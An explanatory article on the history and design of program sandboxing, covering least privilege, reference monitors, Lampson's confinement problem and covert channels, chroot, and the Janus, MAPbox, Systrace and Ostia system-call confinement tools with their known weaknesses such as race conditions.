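# Sandboxing untrusted programs: from the helper applications of 1996 to today's operating systems, browsers and AI coding agents

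## What does it mean to confine a program?

Sandboxing is the practice of running a program inside a restricted environment, called a sandbox, where it can work freely but can affect little outside. It limits the harm from untrusted code, which includes programs that may be hostile and programs that may be taken over by the data they process. Phones, web browsers and cloud services rely on sandboxing, as do AI coding agents, which are language models connected to tools that edit files and run commands. The need to confine programs arose in the 1960s and 1970s, when people who had no reason to trust one another began to share computers, and much of the vocabulary dates from that time.

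When someone downloads a file that the browser cannot display, the browser passes it to a separate program called a helper application. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) deals with helpers such as Ghostscript, a viewer for PostScript documents. PostScript is a full programming language, so opening a stranger's document means running a program that the stranger wrote. Ghostscript had more than 60,000 lines of C code and complete access to the file system. In older versions, a malicious document could start other programs and read or change the user's files. This could happen even if the viewer's makers meant no harm, because the viewer had all the rights of the person who started it.

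### What the viewer can reach

A running program is a process. Each process has its own address space, the range of memory it can read and write, and the hardware blocks any access outside it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple way to do this. A register in the processor holds a base, the lowest address the program may use, and a bound, the number of locations it may use from there. The hardware allows a reference to address *a* only if base ≤ *a* < base + bound. To prevent ordinary programs from changing these limits, the processor also keeps a "privileged" bit, and the register can change only while that bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that at the same time transfers control to a supervisor program at a planned entry point.

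Modern processors use more elaborate tables, but the arrangement is the same. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has replaced the supervisor and controls files, network and hardware for all programs. A system call transfers control from a program to the kernel. The viewer can perform any computation inside its own address space, but it needs a system call to open a file, start another program or send something over the network.

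The kernel does check these calls. Each file has permissions, often an access control list naming the users who may read or change it. When the viewer tries to open a file, the kernel compares these permissions with the account the viewer runs under, but the result does not depend on which program made the call. The user may read her own tax records and delete her own photographs, so the viewer may too, although it needs to do neither to display a page. At best, ordinary access control stops the damage from spreading to other people's accounts, and Goldberg and colleagues thought that most systems of their day failed to do even that once a determined attacker controlled one account.

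Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy is the principle of least privilege: a program should run with only the rights its task needs. The viewer needs only the one document, some fonts and shared libraries, a window to draw in and a little temporary storage. They paired this principle with the rule that a system should refuse access by default and grant it only when something explicitly permits it. The reason is that a mistake in a list of permissions usually stops some program from working, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been refused and may never be noticed in normal use.

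*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, gave the standard account of what enforcing the list requires. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to program the same machine, and had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks a program's references to data, devices and other programs. One can picture its rules as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, check every reference, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

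The last condition is hard to meet. Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program within its own memory, but it suspended the check whenever the supervisor ran, so the check did not cover every reference. If the supervisor itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The kernels of today's desktop systems have millions of lines of code.

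Since nobody can verify that much code, designers try to expose less of it. The attack surface of a sandbox is all the code outside it that the confined program can reach with its requests. Howard, Pincus and Wing's *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack, where earlier measures had counted bugs. Howard's *Attack Surface* justified this approach on the grounds that most code will fail sooner or later, however carefully it is written. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains by controlling the viewer, for example by taking away its right to read the photo folder. Shrinking the attack surface, for example by taking away system calls that the viewer never uses, reduces the attacker's chances of finding a flaw in the kernel and escaping from the sandbox.

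### Lampson's confinement problem

Even a program that reaches only what it should can leak confidential data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes a customer who borrows a program, which he calls the service, and gives it private data that it needs to do its job. The service's owner would like to have that data. Lampson asks how the customer can be sure that the service will not pass it on.

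Lampson set aside the possibility that the service does its job badly, because wrong output at least leaves the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. He then listed ways the service could leak the customer's data. It could remember the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file in the owner's directory, put it in a temporary file that the owner can read, or send it in a message to another of the owner's programs. It could encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could use the locks that prevent one program from writing a file while another reads it, because whether a file is locked is a signal. Or it could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, while another program measures how the machine speeds up and slows down.

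He sorted these into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are anything the system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read, and he counted the file locks among them. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant to carry information.

Fairly ordinary engineering can close leaks through storage, once someone has found them all. To stop a file lock from leaking information, the system can give the confined program a copy to go on reading, so that an outside writer never learns that the file was in use. Lampson proposed that the customer work out the bill in advance from the owner's published prices, much as in a purchase order, and that the service be allowed only to accept or reject the job.

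Covert channels are hard to handle this way, partly because nobody can list them all. They can also use resources that the kernel has to provide. For example, the kernel cannot deny a program processor time without refusing to run it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there may be no bug to fix. Saltzer and Schroeder warned more generally that any mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them. Sharing is also what makes computers economical, so it is hard to give up.

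Noise does not close a covert channel either. Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can get a message through however faint the signal is, as long as it is not zero. If the receiver misreads each bit independently with probability *p*, the channel can carry at most 1 − H(*p*) bits per signal, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.45, the receiver does barely better than guessing, and the capacity is about 0.007 bits per signal. At a hundred signals a second, an ideal code would still deliver a 256-bit encryption key in about six minutes.

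To shut such a channel completely, the system has to make the program's visible effects follow a pattern that the customer has fixed beforehand. That can mean slowing the program down or generating needless disk activity. Lampson considered this straightforward in concept but possibly inefficient in practice. His less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate, which may be tolerable for a large database but much less so for a short secret key.

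### Two aims under one word

People use "sandbox" for two different protections. One protects the computer from the program. *Advanced Topics in Operating Systems* (Brewer, 1998), lecture notes by one of Goldberg's co-authors, describes the goal as safety rather than correctness, meaning that the program may be broken but cannot hurt anything. The other protection, Lampson's, stops the program from leaking data that it legitimately reads.

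Suppose a taxpayer runs a borrowed tax program in a sandbox. The policy, which is the list of what the program may do, lets it read one file of income records, write one finished return, and contact its maker's server to fetch the current tax tables. If the program is hostile, it still cannot delete anything, install anything or look at the rest of the disk, and the only change it leaves on the computer is the tax return. But it can send the income records to the server in its requests. The sandbox would then have enforced every rule in the policy and protected the computer, but failed to keep the records private.

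The opposite failure is also possible, since a program on a machine with no network connection can still erase the disk. Blocking the connection would have protected the taxpayer from this leak, but the tables would have had to be supplied another way. The subtler leaks on Lampson's list would remain.

File permissions do little for the second aim, because they control whether a program gets the data, not what it does with the data afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder described control that persists after release as putting strings on information. Their example was also a tax adviser, who should not be able to disclose a client's income to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They knew of few systems that attempted such control. One, ADEPT, tracked the secrecy level of everything that went into a file and gave the file the highest of those levels.

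The first aim is also hard to achieve in practice. Lampson wrote that people already knew well enough how to run an untrustworthy program safely, but a year earlier Anderson had reported that every known attempt by a team of testers to break into a real system had succeeded. Both can be right, since Lampson was writing about known methods and Anderson about the systems people had built.

### Chroot and the account called "nobody"

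Unix had two tools that seem suited to confining the document viewer. The chroot system call changes the directory where a process's path lookups begin. If that directory becomes /srv/viewer, then the path /etc/fonts leads the process to /srv/viewer/etc/fonts, and ordinary paths no longer reach the rest of the disk. The setuid call lets a process switch to a different account. Administrators use it to run a program under an account with few rights, often "nobody", so that the kernel's usual account checks restrict what the program can do.

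Neither chroot nor running a program as the user "nobody" amounts to a sandbox. According to Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, the call changes only one part of path lookup and is not meant for security. It leaves the network open and does not stop a program from using up the processor or the disk. A process that keeps administrator rights can also get out, so FreeBSD's *chroot(2)* (2025) advises dropping those rights immediately after the call. For complete isolation, it recommends a stronger mechanism, the jail. A process running as "nobody" can still read anything that every user can read.

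The larger obstacle for the person with the stranger's file was that both tools required the rights of the superuser, the administrator account. Setuid was restricted because a user who could switch to any account could read anybody's files. Chroot was restricted too, even though the call only takes access away, and Young (1983) explained why in *chroot() {and why it's protected}*. Some Unix programs run with administrator rights no matter who starts them, and they rely on files at fixed places, such as the list of passwords. A user who could change where paths begin could give such a program a false version of one of those files. *Chroot Origins* traces both the call and the restriction to the source code of 7th Edition Unix, released in 1979.

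FreeBSD has since fixed this by letting a process set a flag that makes the kernel ignore the special rights of such programs from then on. With the flag set, chroot is safe for everyone to use. FreeBSD's *Proposal* (2025) noted that the system had supported chroot for ordinary users since versions 13.1 and 14.0 but left it off by default, and suggested turning it on. In 1996 no such option existed. An administrator could confine a mail server, but the person about to open the document could not use either tool to confine the viewer. Goldberg and colleagues wanted something that ordinary users could run themselves, so they built Janus instead, which filters the viewer's system calls.

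### Where the boundary can lie

Janus puts its boundary between the process and the kernel. The hardware already separates address spaces, so Janus only has to restrict system calls. Existing programs can run unmodified, as long as they do not need many rights. But a confined program still calls the real kernel, and a flaw in the kernel code behind any call the filter allows can expose the whole machine.

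A boundary can also run inside a single process, with trusted and untrusted code in the same address space. The hardware does not help enforce this boundary, so a compiler, a rewriting tool or a language's runtime must keep the untrusted code within its share of memory. The word "sandboxing" comes from work of this type by Wahbe and colleagues, who rewrote the machine code of untrusted modules. Passing control between the two sides is fast because the kernel need not be involved, but the code has to come in a form that the tool can handle. Goldberg and colleagues objected that Java, which takes this approach, could not help with programs already written in other languages.

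The last place to put the boundary is around a whole guest system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Even if the untrusted program takes over the guest's kernel, the hypervisor still separates it from the host. A hypervisor can be much smaller than a full operating system, which makes it easier to check. Anderson (1972) considered this design in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* and saw its main drawback in how little the guests could share. It suited cases where users needed the same hardware but not the same data. A document viewer fits less well, because the file has to get into the guest and the picture has to get out. The computer also has to run a second operating system to show one page.

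## How did Janus confine a browser's helper applications in 1996?

Goldberg and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented Janus at a security conference in San Jose in July 1996. Janus is an ordinary program that starts a document viewer and checks the viewer's system calls against a policy. If the policy does not permit a call, Janus has the kernel abort it. This requires no changes to the kernel.

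Browsers of the time chose helper applications using a file called .mailcap, which paired each type of document with a program. When a user downloaded a PostScript document, the browser could automatically start Ghostview, a viewer that runs Ghostscript to draw the pages. Goldberg and colleagues assumed that an adversary had written the document and could take control of the viewer through some flaw in it. They did not specify the flaw, so the defence could not depend on knowing it.

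Helper applications were likely to contain flaws because they were large and many had been written with friendly users in mind. The film player mpeg_play had more than 20,000 lines of code, and Ghostscript had three times as many. Janus therefore had to ensure that even an attacker with full control of a helper could not read or change the user's other files, or stop the rest of the system from working. Any damage had to stay within the helper's window, its temporary files and other short-lived objects.

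### The alternatives they rejected

Goldberg and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rewrite every viewer to make it safe, and fixing flaws one at a time had a poor record. They cited twelve security warnings between 1988 and 1995 for the mail server sendmail alone.

Ghostscript's history supports them. PostScript includes commands for working with files, and Ghostscript had an option called SAFER that was supposed to disable the dangerous ones. In 1995 CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes security warnings, reported that SAFER did not fully work in older versions. CERT urged people to install a repaired version and turn SAFER on by default, but this broke some tools that convert PostScript to other formats, because they needed the file commands. According to Ghostscript's *PostScript Language*, SAFER has been the default since version 9.50. Yet in November 2026, The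 Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* described crafted files that escaped these restrictions and ran commands on servers. The developers had fixed the flaw that September, and KBY Technologies' *Ghostscript CVE-2026-125396* reported no known attacks.

Another option was to add protection to the kernel, as several research projects were doing. One, TRON, let the kernel limit the files each process could use. Goldberg and colleagues objected that users would need an administrator to modify and recompile the kernel, so few people would get the protection. They also worried that a bug in the new kernel code could open the whole system to attack. A checker that runs as an ordinary program avoids both problems. If it fails, the kernel's normal access checks still apply, so they argued that the user could be no worse off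 than before.

The normal checks were not enough, because they gave the viewer all of the user's rights. Simple firewalls were not enough either, because they could not distinguish one kind of web traffic from another. A firewall that examined each document before passing it on would have to interpret every file format and language that a document might contain, which would make it as complex as the viewers and no easier to trust.

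### From policy file to dispatch table

Janus is based on the assumption that a program can do little harm without help from the operating system. It therefore does not monitor what the viewer does inside its own address space, even if the viewer rewrites its own code. The checks must run in a separate process, where a hostile viewer cannot alter them. They must also apply to the system calls themselves. Programs normally make these calls through library functions, and some earlier tools replaced those functions with safer versions, but a hostile program can skip the library and call the kernel directly.

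Brewer later described the key idea as guarding only the entrances and exits. Brewer wanted to keep security code separate from application code, because application code will have bugs and a bug in security code is a security hole.

A user or administrator writes the policy in a configuration file. The first word of each line names a module, a piece of code that handles one kind of access, and the rest of the line contains settings for it. The sample policy uses four modules:

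- *basic* handles the calls that are easiest to judge, and needs no settings.
- *putenv* controls the environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. It removes any that the policy does not mention.
- *tcpconnect* controls network connections and denies them by default.
- *path* controls access to files, using patterns such as /tmp/*, which covers everything in the /tmp directory.

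When Janus starts, it reads this file and builds a dispatch table with one entry for each kind of system call, which the kernel identifies by number. Each entry lists the relevant modules' verdicts in the order of the configuration file.

The sample policy always allows a program to close a file or exit, because the kernel's own checks are sufficient for those calls. It always denies mount, which attaches another file system and would fail for an ordinary user anyway, and chdir, which changes the process's working directory. For calls such as open and rename, the decision depends on arguments such as the file name, so the entry for each call contains a function that examines them.

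A module can return "allow", "deny" or "no comment". Janus follows the last "allow" or "deny", and "no comment" leaves the earlier verdict in force. A policy can therefore begin with broad rules and list the exceptions below them. If no module allows a call, Janus denies it by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended.

Because the last verdict overrides earlier ones, one careless line near the end can cancel a prohibition further up. For the most critical files, a module can return a "super-deny", which ends the search so that no later line can reverse it. A "super-allow" also ends the search. Goldberg and colleagues advised using both rarely.

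### Stopping a system call

Janus intercepts system calls through a debugging feature of Solaris, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix. Each running process appears as a file in the directory /proc. SunOS's *proc(4)*, a manual from a slightly earlier release, explains that a program can open this file to control the process and can tell the kernel to stop it whenever it enters or leaves certain system calls. Ordinary users can do this to their own processes, so Janus needs no administrator rights. Many other Unix systems offered only ptrace, an older mechanism that stopped a process at every system call or at none, and often provided no way to cancel a call without killing the process.

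A confined viewer runs as follows:

1. Janus creates a child process, limits the memory it can use, closes any open files it does not need and moves it to a sandbox directory. By default this is a directory under /tmp with a random name.
2. Janus attaches to the child through /proc and marks the system calls at which it should stop. Only then does the child start the viewer.
3. The viewer runs at full speed until it makes a marked call. The kernel puts the viewer to sleep, and Janus wakes up.
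4. Janus reads the number and arguments of the call and works through the matching entry in the dispatch table.
5. If the verdict is "allow", Janus wakes the viewer and the kernel carries out the call. If it is "deny", Janus wakes the viewer with a flag that makes the kernel abandon the call, and the viewer receives an error.

When Janus aborted a forbidden call, Solaris reported the call as "interrupted". Some programs retry interrupted calls, so they could repeat a forbidden call forever. Janus therefore killed a program after 100 identical denials in a row and told the user why. Goldberg and colleagues would have preferred to return an error meaning that the call was not permitted, but Solaris did not support this. Brewer added in 1998 that Janus could not always abort a call, and that when it couldn't, it had to abort the whole application.

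Janus also has to monitor the processes that a viewer creates, such as the Ghostscript process that Ghostview runs. Whenever a traced program creates a child process, Janus makes a copy of itself to trace the child. Solaris does not let a traced program switch off its own tracing or start the Unix programs that always run with administrator rights.

Each stop takes time because the processor has to switch from the viewer to Janus and back. Before the viewer starts, Janus therefore removes the stops for calls that the policy always allows. The most important are read and write, which a viewer makes constantly. These are safe to leave unchecked because they work only on files and connections that the process already has open, and Janus checks the calls that open them. Janus also closes any files left open before the viewer starts, since the viewer could otherwise read or write them unchecked.

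### Ghostview opens a downloaded file

Suppose a user, Ana, downloads a PostScript document, which the browser saves as /tmp/paper.ps, and Ghostview starts under Janus with the sample policy. Ghostview has to read the document and a shared library, such as /usr/lib/libc.so, which is a file of code that many programs use. But the document is hostile and makes Ghostview try to write to Ana's .rhosts file, which lists people on other machines who may log in to her account without a password.

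The table below shows the verdict of each relevant *path* rule, in the order of the policy file. A dash means "no comment".

| Rule | Read /tmp/paper.ps | Read /usr/lib/libc.so | Write /home/ana/.rhosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-deny all access to .rhosts and three similar files | – | – | super-deny |
| Allow reading and writing everywhere | allow | allow | not reached |
| Deny reading and writing for paths that begin with "/" | deny | deny | not reached |
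| Allow reading in the library directories | – | allow | not reached |
| Allow reading in /tmp and /var/tmp | allow | – | not reached |
| **Outcome** | **allowed** | **allowed** | **denied** |

These two rules allow everything and then deny every path that begins with "/". Such a path starts from the top of the file system, while a plain name like "notes" refers to a file in the directory where the process is working, so the rules give the viewer free use of its sandbox directory and nothing else. Janus also denies any path containing "..", which would lead to the directory above, and the ban on chdir keeps the viewer from switching to another directory. The remaining rules make exceptions for the few other places the viewer needs.

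In this example the write to .rhosts would have failed even without the super-deny, because the path begins with "/". The super-deny protects against later mistakes. For instance, an administrator might add a line at the end that lets viewers write anywhere in /home so that they can save their settings. Without the super-deny, that line would also expose .rhosts. The sample policy handles settings better by setting the environment variable for the home directory to the sandbox directory, so a program that consults the variable saves its files there.

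The policy grants more access than least privilege allows. Ghostview can read everything in /tmp that Ana can read, not only the document she opened. It can also start any of the usual Unix commands, although Janus traces those as well. Goldberg and colleagues offered the policy only as an example. It protects the contents of Ana's other temporary files mainly by forbidding every network connection except one to the display, which leaves the viewer nowhere to send them.

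### Why the display needed Xnest

Ghostview needs a window to show a page. On Unix, the X Window System provided windows. In X, a program called the X server controls the screen, keyboard and mouse, and applications connect to it as clients. Any client that could connect had full access to the other clients. Keith Packard, a developer of X, explains in *Security Ideas* that programs that manage other programs' windows use the same protocol as ordinary applications, and that by default the server does not protect clients from each other.

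Two months before the Janus paper appeared, *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns* (Wiggins, 1996) reported that a hostile X client could steal information from other clients, including what the user typed into them. It could also block them, imitate them, or destroy or alter their data. Without opening any forbidden file, a hijacked Ghostview with a direct connection to the X server might have picked up a password that Ana typed into another window.

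Janus therefore connects the viewer to Xnest, a second X server that displays its whole screen inside one window of the real server. As Matic's manual *Xnest* explains, Xnest is a client of the real server, but to its own clients it looks like an ordinary X server. The viewer still has full access to the other clients of Xnest, but Ana's other programs are not among them. Janus sets the display environment variable to Xnest's address, and the *tcpconnect* module denies connections to any other display, even if a hostile viewer ignores the variable.

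This part of the policy is easy to get wrong because a program under Solaris must open a device file to use the network, so the *path* rules have to permit that. Only *tcpconnect* then limits the program's connections, and a comment in the sample policy warns administrators to make sure they load it.

Goldberg and colleagues admitted that Xnest was larger and more complex than they would have liked. According to Matic, it still crashed at random and probably leaked memory. Xnest passes almost every window or graphics request to the real server, where it has the same full access as any other client. An attacker who took over Xnest could therefore reach the programs it was supposed to protect.

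The developers of X soon added protection to the server itself, and Wiggins (1996) published a standard for it, *Security Extension Specification*, that November. According to X.Org's page *Security*, the extension divides clients into trusted and untrusted ones and stops the untrusted ones from reading other clients' windows or stealing their input, although it has several limitations. *Xlibre 25.0 summer solstice release* (Weigelt, 2025) announced a new way to separate X clients where the 1996 extension is not sufficient. That release still includes Xnest, but Solaris has dropped it, and Oracle's *Xnest (1)* points users to two other servers that do a similar job.

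### What the tests measured

To install Janus, a user only had to put the word "janus" in front of the viewer's name in .mailcap, and an administrator could do the same for everyone on the system. Goldberg and colleagues ran five existing viewers this way, for documents, pictures and films, and all of them worked normally under the restrictive policy. They also ran two command shells, which behaved normally until someone tried to break the policy.

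Janus's developers timed Ghostscript and mpeg_play on an otherwise idle single-processor SPARCstation 20. Ghostscript displayed every page of seven PostScript files, ranging from 9 KB to 1.7 MB, without waiting for user input. Mpeg_play showed nine films of 18 to 400 frames. Each file was run 50 times under Janus and 50 times without it. Only the Janus runs used Xnest, so the comparison included the proxy's overhead.

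They plotted the average time under Janus against the average time without it and drew a box around each point to show one standard deviation. A box entirely above the diagonal, where the two times are equal, would have meant a significant slowdown. They found no significant slowdown for either program.

This test is lenient. If the times in both sets have a standard deviation of σ and the box extends that far in each direction, the box still touches the diagonal when Janus adds as much as 2σ to the running time. But with 50 runs in each set, the standard error of the difference between the averages is σ√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2σ, so comparing the averages directly could have revealed a slowdown of about 0.4σ. The results suggest that users probably would not have noticed a delay, but they do not rule out a small one.

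The timings also depend on the choice of programs. Viewers spend most of their time on computation and on reads and writes, none of which Janus intercepts. A program that opens thousands of small files would stop much more often, and the timings do not cover that case.

There is less evidence about Janus's security. Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, 800 for the framework and 1,300 for the modules. That is about a thirtieth of the size of Ghostscript, and small enough for one person to read in full, as Anderson had asked of a reference monitor. However, the count leaves out Xnest and the Solaris tracing code, and a serious flaw in either could defeat the sandbox. Goldberg and colleagues tested Janus only with what they called "simple sanity checks". They wrote that more work was needed and invited outside experts to look for flaws. Later researchers found that filters of this kind are easy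 to get subtly wrong.

### The limits they admitted

Janus suits programs that need few rights. It can easily give a viewer access to a preferences file, but it is of little use for a program designed to use the whole file system. Goldberg and colleagues suggested that developers consider this when they write new applications.

Janus's designers considered its dependence on one operating system a more fundamental limit. Janus was written for Solaris 2.4, and anyone who moved it to another system would have to analyse the new system's calls, since a call that is harmless on one system may be dangerous on another. The new system would also need to let one process intercept another's calls. The designers thought that some other versions of Unix would qualify, but they ruled out MS-DOS and Microsoft Windows, which ran on most personal computers at the time.

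Goldberg and colleagues hoped to extend Janus to more ambitious programs. They were already experimenting with running Java applets (small programs embedded in web pages) inside it, to add a second barrier in case Java's own protection failed. By 1998, according to Brewer, the programs that ran under Janus included Java and sendmail, the mail server with a long record of flaws.

The browser itself was harder to confine. Like the helpers, it was a large program that interpreted strangers' data, and someone had already found a serious memory error in an earlier version of Netscape, a popular browser of the time. Running the browser under Janus would also have confined every helper it started. But Goldberg and colleagues had denied helpers all outside connections, partly because some machines accept any request from a familiar address, and partly because of covert channels, which are hidden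 ways to leak data. They could not do the same to a browser, which needs the network above all, as well as its configuration files and a cache.

Janus's developers left confining the browser itself for later work. They hoped to send its traffic through filtering proxies like those used by firewalls, but they had no general way to make an uncooperative program use a proxy. For the display, Janus could set an environment variable that pointed the program to Xnest and block everything else, which worked as long as the program used that variable.

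## Why was filtering system calls from another process hard to get right?

Janus's sample policy suited document viewers, and anyone who wanted to confine another kind of program had to write a new one. The first successors of Janus tried to make policies easier to write but kept its basic design, in which a separate process, the monitor, approves or refuses a system call and the kernel then carries it out if approved. Between 2003 and 2007, researchers showed that separating the check from the execution itself created security flaws, and that better policies could not remove the worst of them.

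### MAPbox sorted programs by behaviour

A separate policy for each program can be precise, but writing them all takes a lot of work on a machine such as a web host, where customers keep adding their own programs. In *MAPbox*, Acharya and Raje (2000) proposed writing one policy for each kind of program instead. They traced the system calls of 50 programs and defined 14 behaviour classes, each with the resources its job required. A "transformer", such as a compression program, may read one file and write another. A "browser" may connect to listed hosts, and any program it starts runs under the stricter rules for a "viewer".

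The supplier of a program labels it with one of these classes as a promise of how it will behave, much as web servers label documents by type. The user keeps a list that pairs each label she accepts with a sandbox, which limits what programs with that label may do. MAPbox does not run a program whose label is not on the list.

Acharya and Raje tested 100 programs, including the original 50, and 91 completed their test tasks under the correct label. Five of the nine failures involved unsafe operations, such as an image viewer's attempt to scan every window on the screen. Two more, the compiler gcc and the editor Emacs, worked out their current directory by stepping up through its parent directories. MAPbox judged each call separately, so it refused steps that were harmless as a sequence. The last two did not fit any class. Only three of the nine failures came from the 50 programs not used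 to define the classes, so the classes also worked for programs outside the first sample.

They then gave each of the 100 programs a wrong label, chosen to permit something the right label did not. None finished its task. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because these were ordinary programs and none was trying to misuse the extra access.

MAPbox added less than 5% to the response time of web scripts and between 1% and 33% to the running time of local programs. About two thirds of the time spent in MAPbox itself went on working out which file a name referred to, a step that turned out to be a weak point of filtering system calls from another process.

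### Systrace learned policies from observed runs

Systrace could write much of a policy automatically. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes a training run in which Systrace records the system calls a program makes and adds a line permitting each call the policy does not yet cover. Some lines need editing afterwards. If a program creates a temporary file with a random name, such as /tmp/confJ31A69, the rule has to be changed to /tmp/conf* to match the file created on the next run.

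This method is safe only if the program is not malicious and processes only harmless data during training, since otherwise the policy would permit the attack too. A training run is also unlikely to exercise everything a program can do, so Systrace can ask the user about any call that the policy does not cover. The user may find it hard to tell whether the program is using an unfamiliar feature or someone has taken it over. Once the policy is final, Systrace can refuse and log such calls without asking.

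A Michigan company that provided Unix accounts used Systrace to confine more than 200 users, with policies for about 250 programs. The average policy permitted 71 of the several hundred system calls on a typical Unix system. This shrinks the attack surface considerably, although the count doesn't measure how dangerous the permitted calls are.

Systrace also put a small part of the work in the kernel, which could immediately approve calls that were always safe. Approval in the kernel raised the time for a trivial system call from 0.35 microseconds to 0.46, while approval by the monitor raised it to 37.71, mostly because of the switch to the monitor and back. Compressing a file took almost no extra time under Systrace, but a software build, which opens many files, took 31% longer.

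### Garfinkel's pitfalls

By 2003, Janus had gone through several rewrites and ran on Linux with its own kernel module, which stopped system calls and passed their details to the monitor. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the mistakes Janus's developers had made. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) use this paper and the original Janus paper to explain why the approach was so difficult.

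Some mistakes arose because the monitor kept its own records of information already held in the kernel. For example, Janus recorded which protocol a network connection used when the program created it, and relied on that record later. Programs refer to connections by number, and the developers had overlooked some calls that change which connection a number refers to, so the record could be wrong. Nobody noticed for several years, although the developers were experienced Unix programmers and other people had reviewed the code. The fix was to get the information from the kernel each time.

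File names caused similar trouble. The same name can refer to different files in two processes, for instance if they have different root directories. Janus at first resolved names itself and got some cases wrong. Its developers then had the kernel's code resolve them on behalf of the confined process, which also removed several hundred lines from the part of Janus that applied the policy.

A policy can also block the obvious route to a resource and miss an indirect one. A program that cannot open a file may be able to get its contents from a system service, or receive the file already open from another process. Two confined programs can combine their rights. If one can read private data, the other can use the network, and the two can communicate, the data can leave the machine. This is an instance of Lampson's confinement problem. Garfinkel advised identifying every route, direct and indirect,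 before deciding what to allow. This is difficult on Unix, and Provos acknowledged that Systrace could not monitor what a service did on a program's behalf.

Refusing a call can also cause harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and give them up with a system call, but never check whether the call succeeded. If the sandbox refuses it, the program keeps running with full rights. Garfinkel recommended generally allowing calls that reduce a program's rights, and stopping the program if the policy has to forbid one. For other resources, the sandbox can often supply a private copy instead of an error, so the program keeps working. Systrace let the policy specify which error a refused call returned, so the error could be that a file did not exist rather than that access was denied.

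### The gap between check and use

The most serious kind of problem was the race condition, an error that depends on timing. The monitor checks and approves a request, and the kernel carries it out a moment later. If something the request depends on changes in between, the kernel may do something the monitor never approved.

The request itself can change after the filter checks it. The kernel copies simple numbers as soon as a call begins, but a file name stays in the program's memory until the kernel needs it, and the program's other threads can write to that memory. Seccomp, a later Linux filter, avoids this problem by checking only the numbers. Janus's kernel module copied file names and network addresses into protected memory before the check, which took about a quarter of the module's code. Threads can also share settings such as the current directory. Janus had no good solution for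 this, so it did not allow programs with several threads.

The file system is harder still, because every process on the machine shares it. A name that led to a harmless file during the check may lead to a different one by the time the kernel opens it, typically through a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another file. Garfinkel describes three attempts to prevent this by forbidding certain uses of links, each stricter than the last, but all of them left gaps. Garfinkel concluded that allowing some calls and refusing others did not seem able to solve the problem in general. Making programs open files carefully, one directory at a time, could work, as could having a trusted process open the files for them.

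Provos thought Systrace had closed the gap. It replaced each file name with the fully resolved version the monitor had checked, kept that version in memory the program could not change, and stopped the kernel from following further links. But in 2007, Robert Watson of the University of Cambridge demonstrated attacks on protections built on Systrace and on another toolkit for wrapping system calls.

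In Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson writes that developers had wrongly treated a system call as a single, indivisible event. Another process can run partway through a call, either on a second processor or when a single processor switches between processes. Watson found the race easy to create on both kinds of machine, so defenders could not reasonably ignore it as a rare accident.

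The makers of the affected systems had at least six months' notice. According to OSNews, NetBSD turned Systrace off by default in its next release, and the developers of Sysjail, a sandbox built on Systrace, withdrew it and advised against using it at all. OpenBSD did not remove Systrace until 2016, according to a reader's comment under the release announcement *OpenBSD 6.0* (2016).

### Ostia opened files on the program's behalf

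Garfinkel had already tried having a trusted process open files. In *Ostia*, Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) built a complete sandbox around this idea and compared it with J2, the rewritten Janus. They called J2's design "filtering" and Ostia's "delegation".

Under Ostia, the confined program cannot open files or network connections itself. A small kernel module refuses a fixed list of calls, whatever their arguments. Each confined process has a broker, called an agent in Ostia, that opens permitted resources and passes them to the process. It can do this because Unix represents an open file by a number called a descriptor, and one process can pass a descriptor to another. Once the program has the descriptor, it reads and writes the file directly, at full speed.

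Existing programs are not written to request files from an agent, so Ostia loads a library into the program's memory to turn the forbidden calls into messages to the agent. The sandbox's security does not depend on this library, because even if a hostile program tampered with it, the kernel would still refuse direct access and the agent would still check every message.

Suppose Ana's document viewer opens /tmp/paper.ps. The table shows how each design handles this request, and lists the size of each kernel module and the measured time to open a file.

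| | Filtering (J2) | Delegation (Ostia) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The viewer asks the kernel to open the file | The library sends the file name to the agent |
| Check | The kernel suspends the viewer while the monitor checks the name | The agent checks the name |
| Opening | The kernel looks up the name and opens the file for the viewer | The agent opens the file itself |
| Result | The viewer gets a descriptor from the kernel | The viewer gets a descriptor from the agent |
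| Code in the kernel module | 1,400 lines | 200 lines |
| Time to open a file (3.92 microseconds with no sandbox) | 20.42 microseconds | 31.16 microseconds |

In a filtering sandbox, the monitor approves a file name, and the kernel then opens whatever that name leads to. Ostia used delegation instead, so the same process checked the name and opened the file, working from its own copy of the name. Other threads in the viewer could not alter that copy, so Ostia could run multithreaded programs.

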